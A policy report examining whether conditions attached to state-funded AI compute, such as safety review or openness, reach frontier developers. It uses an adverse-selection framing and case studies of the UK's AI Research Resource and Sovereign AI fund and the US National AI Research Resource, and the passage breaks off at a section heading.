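# Who accepts the conditions attached to public AI compute, and whether those conditions reach anyone else

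## What adverse selection means when a state offers compute with conditions

Public compute is computing power for artificial intelligence that a state owns, pays for or subsidises and then allocates to users it chooses. "Compute" means the specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), that developers use to train and run AI models, along with the software and data centres needed to use them. States have supplied scientists with supercomputers since the late twentieth century for work such as weather forecasting and climate research. By the early 2020s, most universities and young companies could no longer afford to train large AI models, and governments began to build machines for AI, arrange time on private ones, or hand out vouchers that pay part of a cloud computing bill.

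State offers of compute often come with conditions, such as working inside the country, publishing results or letting officials see how the machines were used. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that works on data and AI, suggested that governments could also require safety testing, so long as the requirements did not deter valuable research. But nobody has to accept the conditions. A university group that is short of chips has good reason to sign, while a company with its own data centres can ignore the offer, and that company's models matter most for safety. Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts the wrong people, and the term fits here with some alteration.

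### Who counts as a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, today mostly on machines it owns or rents privately. Where the frontier begins is partly a matter of convention. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses a threshold from the EU's AI Act, which puts a model at the frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. The paper also covers smaller models when the claims about them concern dangerous capabilities or the case for releasing them, because a developer could otherwise train a small but dangerous model just under the limit. A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper, so *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one that rises over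 time and applies to only a few systems.

The group is small by any of these tests, and it includes almost no universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that companies made almost 90% of the notable AI models of 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. "Notable" is a wider category than "frontier", so companies' share of frontier models is presumably higher still. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, describes the chip clusters behind frontier models as available to "only a handful of firms and states".

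### What states ask for in return

A condition is something a recipient must do, or refrain from doing, in return for public compute. An eligibility rule determines who may apply at all, but the two can be hard to tell apart. Davies and Vipra report that Saudi Arabia offers subsidised compute only to startups that register in the country. A foreign startup might read that as an eligibility rule that excludes it or as a condition it can meet by registering.

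Conditions on location and openness are common in the international table in Davies and Vipra's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024). The EU's shared supercomputers serve organisations from the EU and participating states, and Chinese provinces and cities attach local requirements to their own schemes, some of which take 40–50% off a startup's computing costs. The EU programme gives research projects free access and requires them to publish. Open publication and particular licences were the most common requirements in most of the jurisdictions the interviews covered. For an AI model, the strict version of openness is open weights, which means the developer publishes the model's learned numbers so that others can run and change it.

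Reporting conditions let the state see how its machines are used. India combines its subsidy with government oversight to stop recipients reselling chip time, and the table's entry for China includes registration of large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Security requirements tend to arise where government agencies are the users. A state could also ask for shares in a recipient company or a cut of its profits, but few do. Davies and Vipra attribute this to the programmes' focus on basic research rather than lucrative products.

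The remaining condition is ethics and safety review. The Ada Lovelace Institute's list of common conditions includes "development practices and safety requirements", but American evidence suggests that such terms are rare in federal grants. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) collected 40,514 US federal grant notices from 2009 to 2024. It found 407 that funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it, and only nine programmes with AI-specific criteria or conditions. The count covers grants of money rather than compute and leaves out defence and intelligence agencies, but it gives a fair idea of how US agencies usually fund AI, with few rules about its use. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, made an exception in January 2025, after the period of the count. It asked applicants who wanted to evaluate AI in the criminal legal system to identify the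 safety and rights risks of their own studies.

The type of condition matters because several have little to do with danger. A developer that moves its office or hands over shares still has the same model. Publishing a model's weights can reduce risk because outsiders can examine them, but it can also increase risk because nobody can recall them. A government that wants conditions to reduce risk is mostly relying on safety review, security and some kinds of reporting.

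### From used cars and insurance to computing grants

The standard account of adverse selection begins with Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, in which sellers of used cars know how good their cars are and buyers do not. In its numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so there can be only one price. At a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which is worth three quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. Lowering the price drives out the best remaining cars, and buyers won't pay that price either, so no trade takes place at any price.

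Akerlof thought that medical insurance for people over 65 worked the same way. As the premium rises, the people who still buy are those most certain they will need treatment, so the average applicant is sicker. He cited an insurance textbook for the point that adverse selection is possible whenever the customer "has freedom to buy or not to buy". Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, modelled what insurers can do when they cannot tell which customers have a high probability of an accident and which a low one. If a stable outcome exists at all in their model, it has two contracts. High-risk customers choose full cover at a high premium, and low-risk customers choose cheaper partial cover.

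*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the Nobel prize that Akerlof and Stiglitz shared with Michael Spence, remarks that economists increasingly prefer the term "hidden information", which describes the cause, to "adverse selection", which describes the consequence. The consequence carries over to public compute, but the cause mostly does not. A ministry knows which companies train the largest models. It may not know how risky a given project is, or how little a company would value a grant, but it is not in the position of a car buyer who cannot tell two cars apart.

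An insurer worries that too many risky customers will sign up, whereas a state that attaches safety conditions to compute worries that the riskiest developers will stay out, leaving a lower-risk pool of universities and startups. From here on, this report uses "adverse selection" to mean that the developers the state most needs to reach are the least likely to accept its offer. As in the original theory, participants are free to decline, and their choice is correlated with their risk, because wealth and chips make a developer both more dangerous and less interested in the offer.

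Like a higher insurance premium, heavier conditions first drive away whoever has the best alternative, so a government that tightens its safety terms may bind fewer of the developers it had in mind. Insurers can offer a menu of policies so that customers' choices reveal their risk, but the state doesn't need one because it can already see who the frontier developers are. It can make a named company a separate offer, or it can drop the offer and legislate. Akerlof similarly counted adverse selection as a major argument for Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people.

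### When a developer accepts

In their insurance model, Rothschild and Stiglitz assume that a person buys a contract only if it leaves them at least as well off as having no contract. Similarly, a developer accepts a grant of public compute if V > C, where V is what the grant is worth to that developer, compared with what it could get elsewhere, and C is the full cost of complying. C includes paperwork, delay, legal fees, the risk of putting code on somebody else's machines, and whatever the developer gives up by publishing.

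Suppose a state offers a grant of 50,000 GPU hours and asks for open weights in return. A GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and its market price is $2. The figures in this example are invented.

| | Startup | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips it already has | 32 | 100,000 |
| Time in which those chips would do the same work | about 9 weeks | 30 minutes |
| Value of the grant (V) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
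| Application, legal and security review | $10,000 | $150,000 |
| Loss from publishing the model's weights | $30,000 | $500 million |
| Net result with the openness condition | +$60,000 | about −$500 million |
| Net result without it | +$90,000 | −$50,000 |

The startup accepts the grant with or without the openness condition. Its true gain is probably larger than the table shows, because a young company often cannot raise the cash to buy the chip time. Davies and Vipra heard that even modest access to GPUs can be transformative for smaller companies. The frontier developer declines in both cases. Without the condition, it declines because the grant is worth less than the legal costs of taking it, and a grant 50% larger would let it break even. With the condition, the state would have to offer 250 million GPU hours to make up for the developer's loss, which is as much as its entire fleet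 provides in about three and a half months. A larger grant can therefore cover the cost of paperwork, but it will hardly ever make up for a condition that affects what the company sells.

The other way to change the result is to worsen the alternative. V depends on what the developer could get elsewhere, and if the state controls the only source of advanced chips, V becomes the value of the whole business. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "compute reserve", a public body that would buy most or all cutting-edge AI chips and sell or lease them, and notes that developers would have reason to take part if the reserve were their main or only source of such chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly raises the possibility of making access to the latest chips conditional on joining a scheme of frontier regulation.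 Either arrangement would probably bring in the largest companies, but a grant that no developer could do without would in effect be a licence. The 2024 paper also lists serious drawbacks to a reserve, which would require large sums of public capital, hold chips that lose value in storage, and give a great deal of power to whoever runs it.

### Headcount and coverage

Governments usually report how many people a programme has served. The more useful figure for safety is coverage, meaning the share of total risk, rather than of developers, that falls under the conditions.

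Suppose that 99 small labs each carry a risk of 1, in some common unit, and three frontier developers each carry a risk of 300. The small labs accept the conditions and the frontier developers do not. The programme can then report that it binds 99 of 102 developers, or 97%, but the conditions cover only 99 of the 999 units of total risk, or just under 10%. Signing up another 99 small labs would raise the share of risk covered to 18%, whereas signing up one frontier developer instead would raise it to 40%.

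The risk of 300 assigned to each frontier developer is an assumption, and the coverage figure depends heavily on it. If each carried a risk of 33, coverage would be one half. At 3 it would be 92%, and headcount would be a good guide. There is no agreed unit of risk for AI developers. Training compute is a convenient stand-in, but it can mislead, which is why there is a backstop for small but dangerous models. The argument needs no precise ratio, but it does assume that the top few developers carry far more risk than the rest combined.

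Acceptance by a large company can also be misleading. If a condition applies only to the project that used the public machines, a frontier developer could use the 50,000 GPU hours for a side project, publish the result and leave the rest of its work unchanged. Headcount would rise to 100 of 102, but coverage would barely change. A signature also doesn't guarantee compliance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to be sure that researchers use granted compute for its stated purpose among its unsolved questions.

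Real programmes roughly show the gap between the two measures. In its first 30 months, the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource reached every state and helped about 900 groups of researchers and teachers, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. Much of that reach is in academia, where Epoch AI found none of the notable models of 2024. Proposals for auditing AI companies face the same problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that every frontier developer should undergo outside audits, "not merely the most safety-conscious", and warns that a government's purchasing power only affects companies that sell to it. One of its examples of a company with little interest in such sales is Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise releasing products.

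Coverage deliberately excludes spillover, which is the effect of a condition on developers who never accepted it. For example, a practice that began in funded laboratories might spread to companies. A programme with 10% coverage could still matter a great deal if its spillover were large.

### Exclusion, refusal and lack of need

When a frontier developer is missing from a list of recipients, there is often no evidence that it turned the conditions down.

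A company may be absent because the programme's rules barred it, which can be checked by reading them. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, coded the published terms of ten schemes that give academics and non-profit researchers access to frontier AI or AI computing. Most of the schemes belong to AI companies or universities; only the US pilot was run by a public agency. Nine stated who could apply, and five barred whole types of institution. A company barred in this way has made no decision, so its absence can't be interpreted as a choice. A government that wants such a company to take part would first need to change the rule.

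Refusal is a stronger claim because it requires an eligible developer that knew of the offer and turned it down. Good evidence would be a declined award, an application that the company withdrew after seeing the contract, or a public statement about the terms. A developer's silence is not enough to show refusal. Public statements can also mislead, since a company that found the grant too small may prefer to complain about red tape.

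One reason eligible developers don't apply, and probably a common one, is that the grant is too small to be worth their time. Frontier developers can be short of compute and still have no need for a small grant. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes companies in which serving customers, safety research and research on new capabilities draw on the same chips, so that more for one means less for another. Yet several frontier developers give compute to others. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia were among the companies behind $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits for a US government research consortium. Companies that give on that scale are unlikely to apply for 50,000 GPU hours.

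Under the acceptance rule, C is high if developers stay away because of the conditions, and V is low if they don't need the compute. Either way V < C, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the outcome alone. We could if a state changed either the conditions or the size of the grant and held the other fixed. If frontier developers applied once the conditions were dropped, the conditions had been the obstacle. If they applied once the grant was multiplied, the obstacle had been its size. No government is likely to run this experiment, but governments revise their terms between funding rounds, and different countries make different offers to similar companies. Comparing these offers is a crude test because several things usually change at once, but it is better than guessing from the fact that frontier developers don't apply.

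The claim that small actors rush to accept needs the same caution. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* reports mixed evidence on whether a lack of compute holds academics back. One survey found that most did not feel compute was their main constraint, while other studies found that the shortage limits what they can contribute to frontier research. An award may also lead to nothing. Lavinda followed the case of a 25-seat AI workspace that a company had granted to a research team at a US university. The university required a review even for free tools, and 18 days after the request the researcher still had no decision. Seven of the ten schemes in the study published no measure of use or results, so a count of awards can exaggerate how many people any condition binds.

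### The objection from purpose

One objection is that public compute exists for people who have none. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists narrowing the gap between the AI industry and everyone else as one goal of schemes like the US resource, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) calls for sustained public investment to counteract the compute divide and reduce societies' dependence on the largest technology companies. On this view, it is no flaw in a scheme that frontier developers stay away, and giving compute to one would be a case of what Davies and Vipra call value capture, in which public investment mainly benefits private interests.

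The objection is a sound defence of a programme's access goal, but not of a government's claim that its conditions also make AI safer. The case for safety rules rests on harm to outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to spend on preventing them. Conditions that never reach the companies with the most dangerous systems do not solve that problem, however many universities accept them.

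*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends that governments steer compute for academics towards work that industry is likely to neglect, including the safety and robustness of high-compute models. The compute would then improve safety through the recipients' research, and it would not matter much whether frontier developers had accepted the conditions. Whether the findings would spread beyond the recipients is an empirical question.

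The two goals can also conflict. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and split it between performance, which improves their odds of winning a race, and safety, which lowers the odds of a disaster that hurts everyone. A developer's level of safety is s = A·X^α·p^(−θ), where X is the compute it spends on safety, p is its performance, A and α describe how well safety spending works, and θ describes how much harder a system is to make safe as it grows more capable. In equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing its split, a high θ means that a subsidy that brings a weaker developer closer to the leader tempts both to skimp on safety, and the same money does more for safety if it goes to the leader. Small subsidies to a single developer can make things worse, while a very large one pushes the probability of disaster towards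 zero, because the favoured developer can stop racing. The subsidies in the model act only through prices, with no conditions attached, and new competitors cannot enter. The model's warning applies to subsidies large enough to change who is in the race, and the equivalent of 32 chips running for nine weeks is too small to do that.

Conditions on small recipients can also have a more modest justification, which is to keep the state from paying for harm. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that academic and non-profit users of subsidised compute should be overseen, even though most are likely to do useful things with it, because poorly supervised science funding in other fields has paid for unjustifiably risky research. Bateyko and Levy describe a case from ordinary grantmaking. In 2023 the US housing department funded security cameras for public housing,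 and reporters then showed that some officials had used such cameras, with facial recognition, to watch their own tenants and gather evidence for evictions. The officials had broken no rule, because the grant contained none on the subject. The department banned automated surveillance in later grants. A condition like this has to bind only the people who take the money, so it still works when the largest companies don't apply.

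## The United Kingdom's AI Research Resource and Sovereign AI fund

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the British government's main supply of public compute for AI. It began with two supercomputers, described in the government guidance *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with an H100-class GPU, a type commonly used to train large models. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. In October 2026 Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine, replaced Dawn on the application routes.

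These are powerful machines by the standards of public science. Isambard-AI opened in July 2025 and ranked eleventh in the world that November (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*). A year later it ranked fifteenth, and Dawn had fallen from 92nd to 117th. The government has promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030.

### Who may apply

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, runs most of the application routes with the science ministry. The Sovereign AI fund, a state venture fund, has a separate route for startups.

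| Route | Who may apply | GPU hours per project | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Access | UK-registered micro, small and medium businesses | 20,000 over 3 months | Open |
| Gateway | Universities, industry (including large companies), other organisations | 10,000 over 3 months | Open |
| Innovator | Universities, industry, other organisations | 50,000–150,000 over 6 months | Closed January 2026 |
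| AI for Science | Universities, public research bodies, charities, any UK-registered business | 200,000–1 million over 6 months | Closed December 2025 |
| AI open access call | Universities, industry, public sector, other organisations | 50,000–1.4 million over 6 or 12 months | Closed July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI | UK startups | Up to 1 million | First round closed |

Large organisations can apply to use AIRR, although ministers usually describe it as a service for small users. In a February 2026 answer in the House of Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra called it free for "scientists, public sector organisations, and start-ups and SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). UKRI's notice for the Gateway route, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, sets a subsidy rate for large organisations, so UKRI plainly expects some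 to apply. The AI for Science call, *AIRR Compute Opportunity (2025)*, accepted any business with a British company registration number.

The rules are less clear for the biggest awards. The *AI open access call* invited applications from industry but gave subsidy rates only for micro, small and medium organisations. A large company could have concluded either that it was excluded or that its rate had been left out by mistake, and would probably have had to ask.

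Geography does not keep frontier developers out either. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which set the government's AI policy in 2025, lists Google DeepMind's headquarters and significant OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offices among London's strengths. Any of these companies could base a project in Britain without relocating staff.

### What recipients agree to

Every AIRR project must take place in the UK and must aim to deliver benefits there. The second condition is easy to satisfy, since an applicant only needs to have the aim.

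The more substantial condition comes from the Subsidy Control Act 2022, which limits how far public bodies may favour particular businesses. UKRI applies it by capping the share of a project's costs that the free compute may make up. The company must fund the rest and prove it by listing its costs and any earlier subsidies. Universities are exempt.

On the Gateway route, an award can cover up to 70% of the cost of a feasibility study or industrial research project for a micro or small organisation, 60% for a medium one and 50% for a large one. For experimental development, the category closest to a product, the caps are 45%, 35% and 25%. At the earlier illustrative price of $2 per GPU hour, a Gateway award is worth $20,000. A large company doing experimental development would need a project costing at least $80,000 and would pay $60,000 of that itself. A small company doing the same kind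 of work would need to pay about $24,000.

So the law treats large companies worse, but hardly enough to deter a frontier developer. The company's contribution can include software development and staff training, on which a frontier developer would spend far more than $60,000 anyway. If the 25% cap applied to an award of a million GPU hours, worth $2 million, the company would have to show $6 million of its own spending, which would be a serious obstacle for a young startup but a minor one for a company that trains frontier models.

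Two less obvious terms might bother a large company more. On the Innovator route and the open access call, applicants review one another's proposals. UKRI puts reviewers in separate pools so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a rival, but a company still has to let other applicants read its research plans. UKRI and the ministry also reserve the right to pause a project to free the machines for urgent national work. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* includes the same right for AI for Science awards. An academic group can usually tolerate an interruption, but a company with a product launch date might not want to risk one.

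### Whether any condition concerns safety

The larger routes do assess applications on ethics. Under UKRI's notice for the Innovator route, *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, reviewers score whether applicants have identified the relevant "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations" and how they will manage them. The AI for Science and open access calls have similar criteria.

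The published criteria fall some way short of a safety condition. They do not require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, let officials examine it, or hold back its release if a test goes badly. An applicant working on medical images might score well by writing about patient privacy, which is reasonable for that project.

The two small routes, Rapid Access and Gateway, have lighter requirements. For Rapid Access, UKRI staff check whether the project is in scope, whether AIRR would add value, and whether the compliance information raises concerns. Gateway reviewers look at novelty, expected outputs and fit with government priorities. UKRI also expects recipients to follow its "trusted research" principles, which concern due diligence on collaborations, especially international ones. This is a kind of security condition because it may keep sensitive work from the wrong partner,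 but it does not make a model safer to use.

Successful applicants receive the full award terms in an offer letter and accept them by logging in. The letter could contain a safety clause, though it would be odd for UKRI to attach an important one without mentioning it in the calls. UKRI doesn't ask for open weights in any of the calls either, so the British scheme lacks the condition most likely to cost a commercial developer money.

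### Who uses the machines

In February 2025 the government hired the consultancy London Economics to evaluate AIRR for about £265,000. The contract notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the official register of public contracts, lists "safer AI" among the policy objectives the evaluators were to examine, along with more scientific output, a skilled workforce and wider adoption of AI.

The ministry's baseline evaluation, published in November 2026, covers the set-up and first phase of operation and draws on a survey of users. Salmon reports that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects from 43 institutions. Around two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services, and the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the time and resources required. The evaluators called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable".

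These are users' own judgements, and people who have just received free compute have little reason to criticise it. The survey is better evidence that the application process is tolerable than that the compute led to any particular invention. Salmon's account also includes no finding on safer AI, and it counts university projects but not company ones.

*Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, which the University of Bristol published a year after the launch, reports that Isambard-AI has served around 1,000 projects and over 4,000 users, some of them working on frontier AI safety. The figures support only the conclusion that universities dominated the early use. Subtracting 414 from 1,000 would not give the number of company projects, because the two counts cover different periods and different machines, and the remainder would also include public bodies, charities and any university projects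 that started later.

A second study for the ministry, by the consultancy Technopolis, helps explain why. Technopolis surveyed compute users and found that almost half worked on local or private clusters, and that industry relied heavily on commercial cloud services. National facilities provided just under a third of academic use. The survey probably overstates the role of public machines, because the way Technopolis invited responses favoured people who already used them.

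Technopolis also put current British demand at 33–40 billion H100 hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031, and estimated that national programmes met about 15% of current demand. These two estimates are hard to reconcile. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, but Isambard-AI could supply fewer than 48 million if every chip ran all year. Presumably the 15% reflects where respondents did their work rather than the programmes' share of total chip time. Because no other national machine is vastly larger than Isambard-AI, the public share of chip time would be far below 1%.

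### The Sovereign AI offer

The Sovereign AI fund has £500 million and describes itself as a venture fund backed by the powers of a state. It buys shares in British startups on market terms, usually for £1 million to £10 million. It also offers each startup up to a million GPU hours of "fully funded" access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. Isambard-AI provides the compute, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*.

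A startup does not have to sell shares to the state to get compute from Sovereign AI, a requirement that might have put founders off. The fund's *Procurement* page, which sets out everything it offers besides money, includes rules for reimbursing visa costs. These rules distinguish portfolio companies, which have taken equity investment, from other companies that receive support "such as compute".

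The other conditions are light. Applicants must do substantial AI research and development in the UK. The fund then judges them on four criteria: relevance to British capability, a path to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a material need for compute. Recipients undergo due diligence and must comply with the law, "including UK copyright law". This last condition adds no legal duty, but a developer unsure whether its training data is legal might hesitate to put that data on a government machine.

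The fund treats safety mainly as a type of business to support. One of its five priority sectors is "Trust, Safety & Assurance", which covers companies that test and monitor AI systems. A startup in that sector may win compute because its product could make other companies' models safer, but no published condition requires startups that win the same compute to build new models to test those models.

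Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that startups submitted over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU hours in total. That averages roughly 335,000 hours per application, and the total would use all of Isambard-AI's capacity for about 17 months. In response, the fund doubled the compute available to startups, but it still reserves access for "a small number of strategically significant AI companies". AIRR had enough capacity during the period London Economics studied, but by the end its evaluators thought that further allocations, particularly Sovereign AI's, were making capacity a constraint.

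With this many applicants per place, the government could probably ask for more than it does. Under the acceptance rule, a startup that couldn't get a million GPU hours any other way would accept a fair amount of safety testing before turning the offer down. The fund has chosen not to use much of that bargaining power, at least in its published terms.

### A full grant beside a frontier training run

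An H100-class chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Real training runs get much less than the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, a million GPU hours gives

10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A full Sovereign AI grant provides about 1.4% of that amount of compute, so a developer would need about 70 grants to reach 10²⁶ operations.

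But Kaplan's figure is an upper bound, and some of those models may have used much less. The same grant comes to 14% of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the largest award under the open access call, 1.4 million hours, comes to 20%. With that much compute, a startup could train a capable specialised model from scratch or adapt a large open-weight model that somebody else had paid to train. Neither calculation includes the compute needed for experiments before the final training run or for serving customers, and a frontier developer needs a lot for each.

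| Allocation | Operations at 40% utilisation | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, 10,000 hours | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.14% | 0.014% |
| Rapid Access, 20,000 hours | 2.9 × 10²² | 0.29% | 0.029% |
| Innovator maximum, 150,000 hours | 2.2 × 10²³ | 2.2% | 0.22% |
| Sovereign AI maximum, 1 million hours | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 14% | 1.4% |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 6.9 × 10²⁵ | 690% | 69% |

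A training run using all of Isambard-AI could pass the EU compute threshold in under two months. The British state therefore owns enough compute to train a model that would count as frontier by that measure, but it divides the machine among hundreds of projects.

The UK could meet its target of a twentyfold expansion over five years and still fall further behind private developers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* found that the performance of leading industry systems grew 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for public ones. The UK's target is equivalent to about 1.8-fold a year. If the industry trend continued, the performance of leading private systems would grow about 140-fold over the same five years. That may well not happen, since the paper warns that electricity supply could become a limit.

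### Why frontier developers are missing

Bristol describes Isambard-AI's users as researchers, SMEs and start-ups, and Salmon's account of the evaluation also mentions no frontier developer. Large technology companies take part in AIRR as suppliers, and Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise are all official partners.

Eligibility rules explain part of the absence. Rapid Access is closed to large companies, and Sovereign AI's compute is for startups. The selection criteria for some of the other routes nearly exclude frontier developers. Applicants to the AI for Science and open access calls were asked to show that their progress depended on getting more compute. An early pilot, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, called for some evidence that scale of compute, "not expertise", was holding back the applicant's organisation. A frontier developer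 might honestly claim to be short of chips, but it would struggle to persuade a reviewer that Isambard-AI would solve the shortage.

The Gateway route is the best test, because large companies can apply, the review is light and the conditions are mild. It offers only 10,000 GPU hours, which a company with 100,000 chips would use in six minutes. If a frontier developer ignores this route, by far the most likely reason is that it does not need the compute. The same reason would probably keep most frontier developers away from the other routes even if the government removed every size limit.

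Published accounts of AIRR and the fund contain no good evidence that anyone has refused their conditions. The British case is also weak evidence of how frontier developers would respond to real safety conditions, because the government has never made them an offer that was both large enough to matter and conditional on safety. Supplying a single developer with 10²⁶ operations would take all of Isambard-AI for about a year and a half, leaving no capacity for other users.

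## The US National AI Research Resource, where large AI companies give rather than receive

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main American programme for giving university researchers free access to AI computing. It is led by the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic science. Britain's AIRR is built around a few state-owned machines, whereas NAIRR is mostly a shared point of access to resources that other organisations own, including federal supercomputers, commercial cloud services, data sets and AI models. Large AI companies are not among its intended users, but many of them supply some of these resources.

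### From a $2.6 billion plan to a $35 million centre

Congress asked for a plan for the resource in a 2020 law, and a task force of 12 experts from government, universities and private organisations spent 18 months writing one. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the computing and other resources, buying $750 million of new equipment and services every two years to keep up with the technology. A non-government operator would get about $60 million a year to run the portal, train users and coordinate suppliers.

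The plan was large for its time. At full capacity, it would have given researchers 140–180 million hours on servers with four GPUs each, or 560–720 million GPU hours. If these are annual figures, as the task force's examples suggest, they equal 64,000–82,000 chips running continuously, not far below the 100,000 chips of the hypothetical frontier developer in the earlier example. But the task force wanted to share this capacity among up to 150,000 researchers and students, or about 4,000 GPU hours each, worth $8,000 at the illustrative price of $2 per GPU hour.

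NSF launched a pilot in January 2024, after an executive order from President Biden. The task force had suggested a pilot that would lend out existing resources and wind down once the permanent version was fully working. The pilot was still running two and a half years later. NSF invited bids for a permanent operations centre in September 2025 and announced the winner a year later. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center under a five-year, $35 million award.

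That works out at $7 million a year, about 12% of what the task force budgeted for the operator. The money pays for a portal, user support, training and coordination. The centre depends on federal agencies and companies for the computing itself.

The number of users has still grown quickly. CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reported more than 400 research teams around the time of the 2025 call, and NSF counted over 800 research projects in its September 2026 announcement. The earlier figure of about 900 also includes educators, which probably explains the difference. NSF also reports 6,000 students, but on a page with an older count of 600 projects, so the number is probably higher by now.

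In August 2026, NSF added the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a $100 million programme to widen access through partnerships between states, universities, industry and philanthropy. The new operations centre will coordinate with the hubs. Here too, companies appear as partners who help to provide access.

### Who may use it

The task force's plan and the bill that would make NAIRR permanent set similar limits on who benefits. That bill, the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), was introduced in the House in March 2025 and offers slightly more to small companies than the plan does, and less to large ones.

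| Applicant | Task force plan | CREATE AI Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and non-profits | Yes | Yes |
| Federal agencies and federally funded research centres | Yes | Yes |
| State, local and tribal agencies | Yes | Not listed |
| Small businesses | Yes, with a federal small-business research award or similar | Yes, with funding from any federal executive agency |
| Larger companies | Limited use for research in the public interest, or by paying | Not listed, but officials could add new categories |

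Users must be based in the United States under both versions. The bill also bars anyone who works for, or acts on behalf of, the governments of China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. The pilot's calls for research proposals have used much the same list as the task force, ending with startups and small businesses that hold federal grants.

The federal funding requirement considerably limits which small businesses qualify. The best-known ways to meet it are the Small Business Innovation Research and Small Business Technology Transfer programmes, through which federal agencies fund research at small companies. A startup funded entirely by private investors does not qualify. The British schemes are more open in this respect, since a small company only has to be registered in the UK to apply for Rapid Access.

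The most plausible way for a future frontier developer to become an ordinary user of the resource is through a technical clause in the bill about company size. Federal rules normally count a company's affiliates when deciding whether it is small, which can disqualify a startup if its investors control other businesses. The bill waives that rule. Because federal size limits are based on staff numbers or revenue, not on chips or training runs, a well-funded laboratory with few employees could conceivably qualify once a federal agency had given it some money.

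The rules clearly exclude the established frontier developers, which are too large to count as small businesses. The task force left them a few narrow ways in, which were to apply for limited use in the public interest, buy time if the operator had any to spare, or contribute tools, data, models or computing in exchange for access. With the last option, the state could have asked for something in return. But a company with spare computing to contribute has little reason to want access to a pool built for students and professors.

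The CREATE AI Act has support in both parties but is not yet law. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026, after replacing the text with a version it said made conforming and technical changes. LegiScan's *US HB2385*, which tracks the bill, showed no further action by early September. A bipartisan group of senators has reintroduced a companion bill.

Its House sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has also worked on a broader package. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the draft would combine a permanent NAIRR with safety provisions for frontier models and would override many state AI laws. Any duties for frontier developers would come from the safety provisions and would apply whether or not a company was involved in NAIRR.

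### The reviews in the plan and in the pilot

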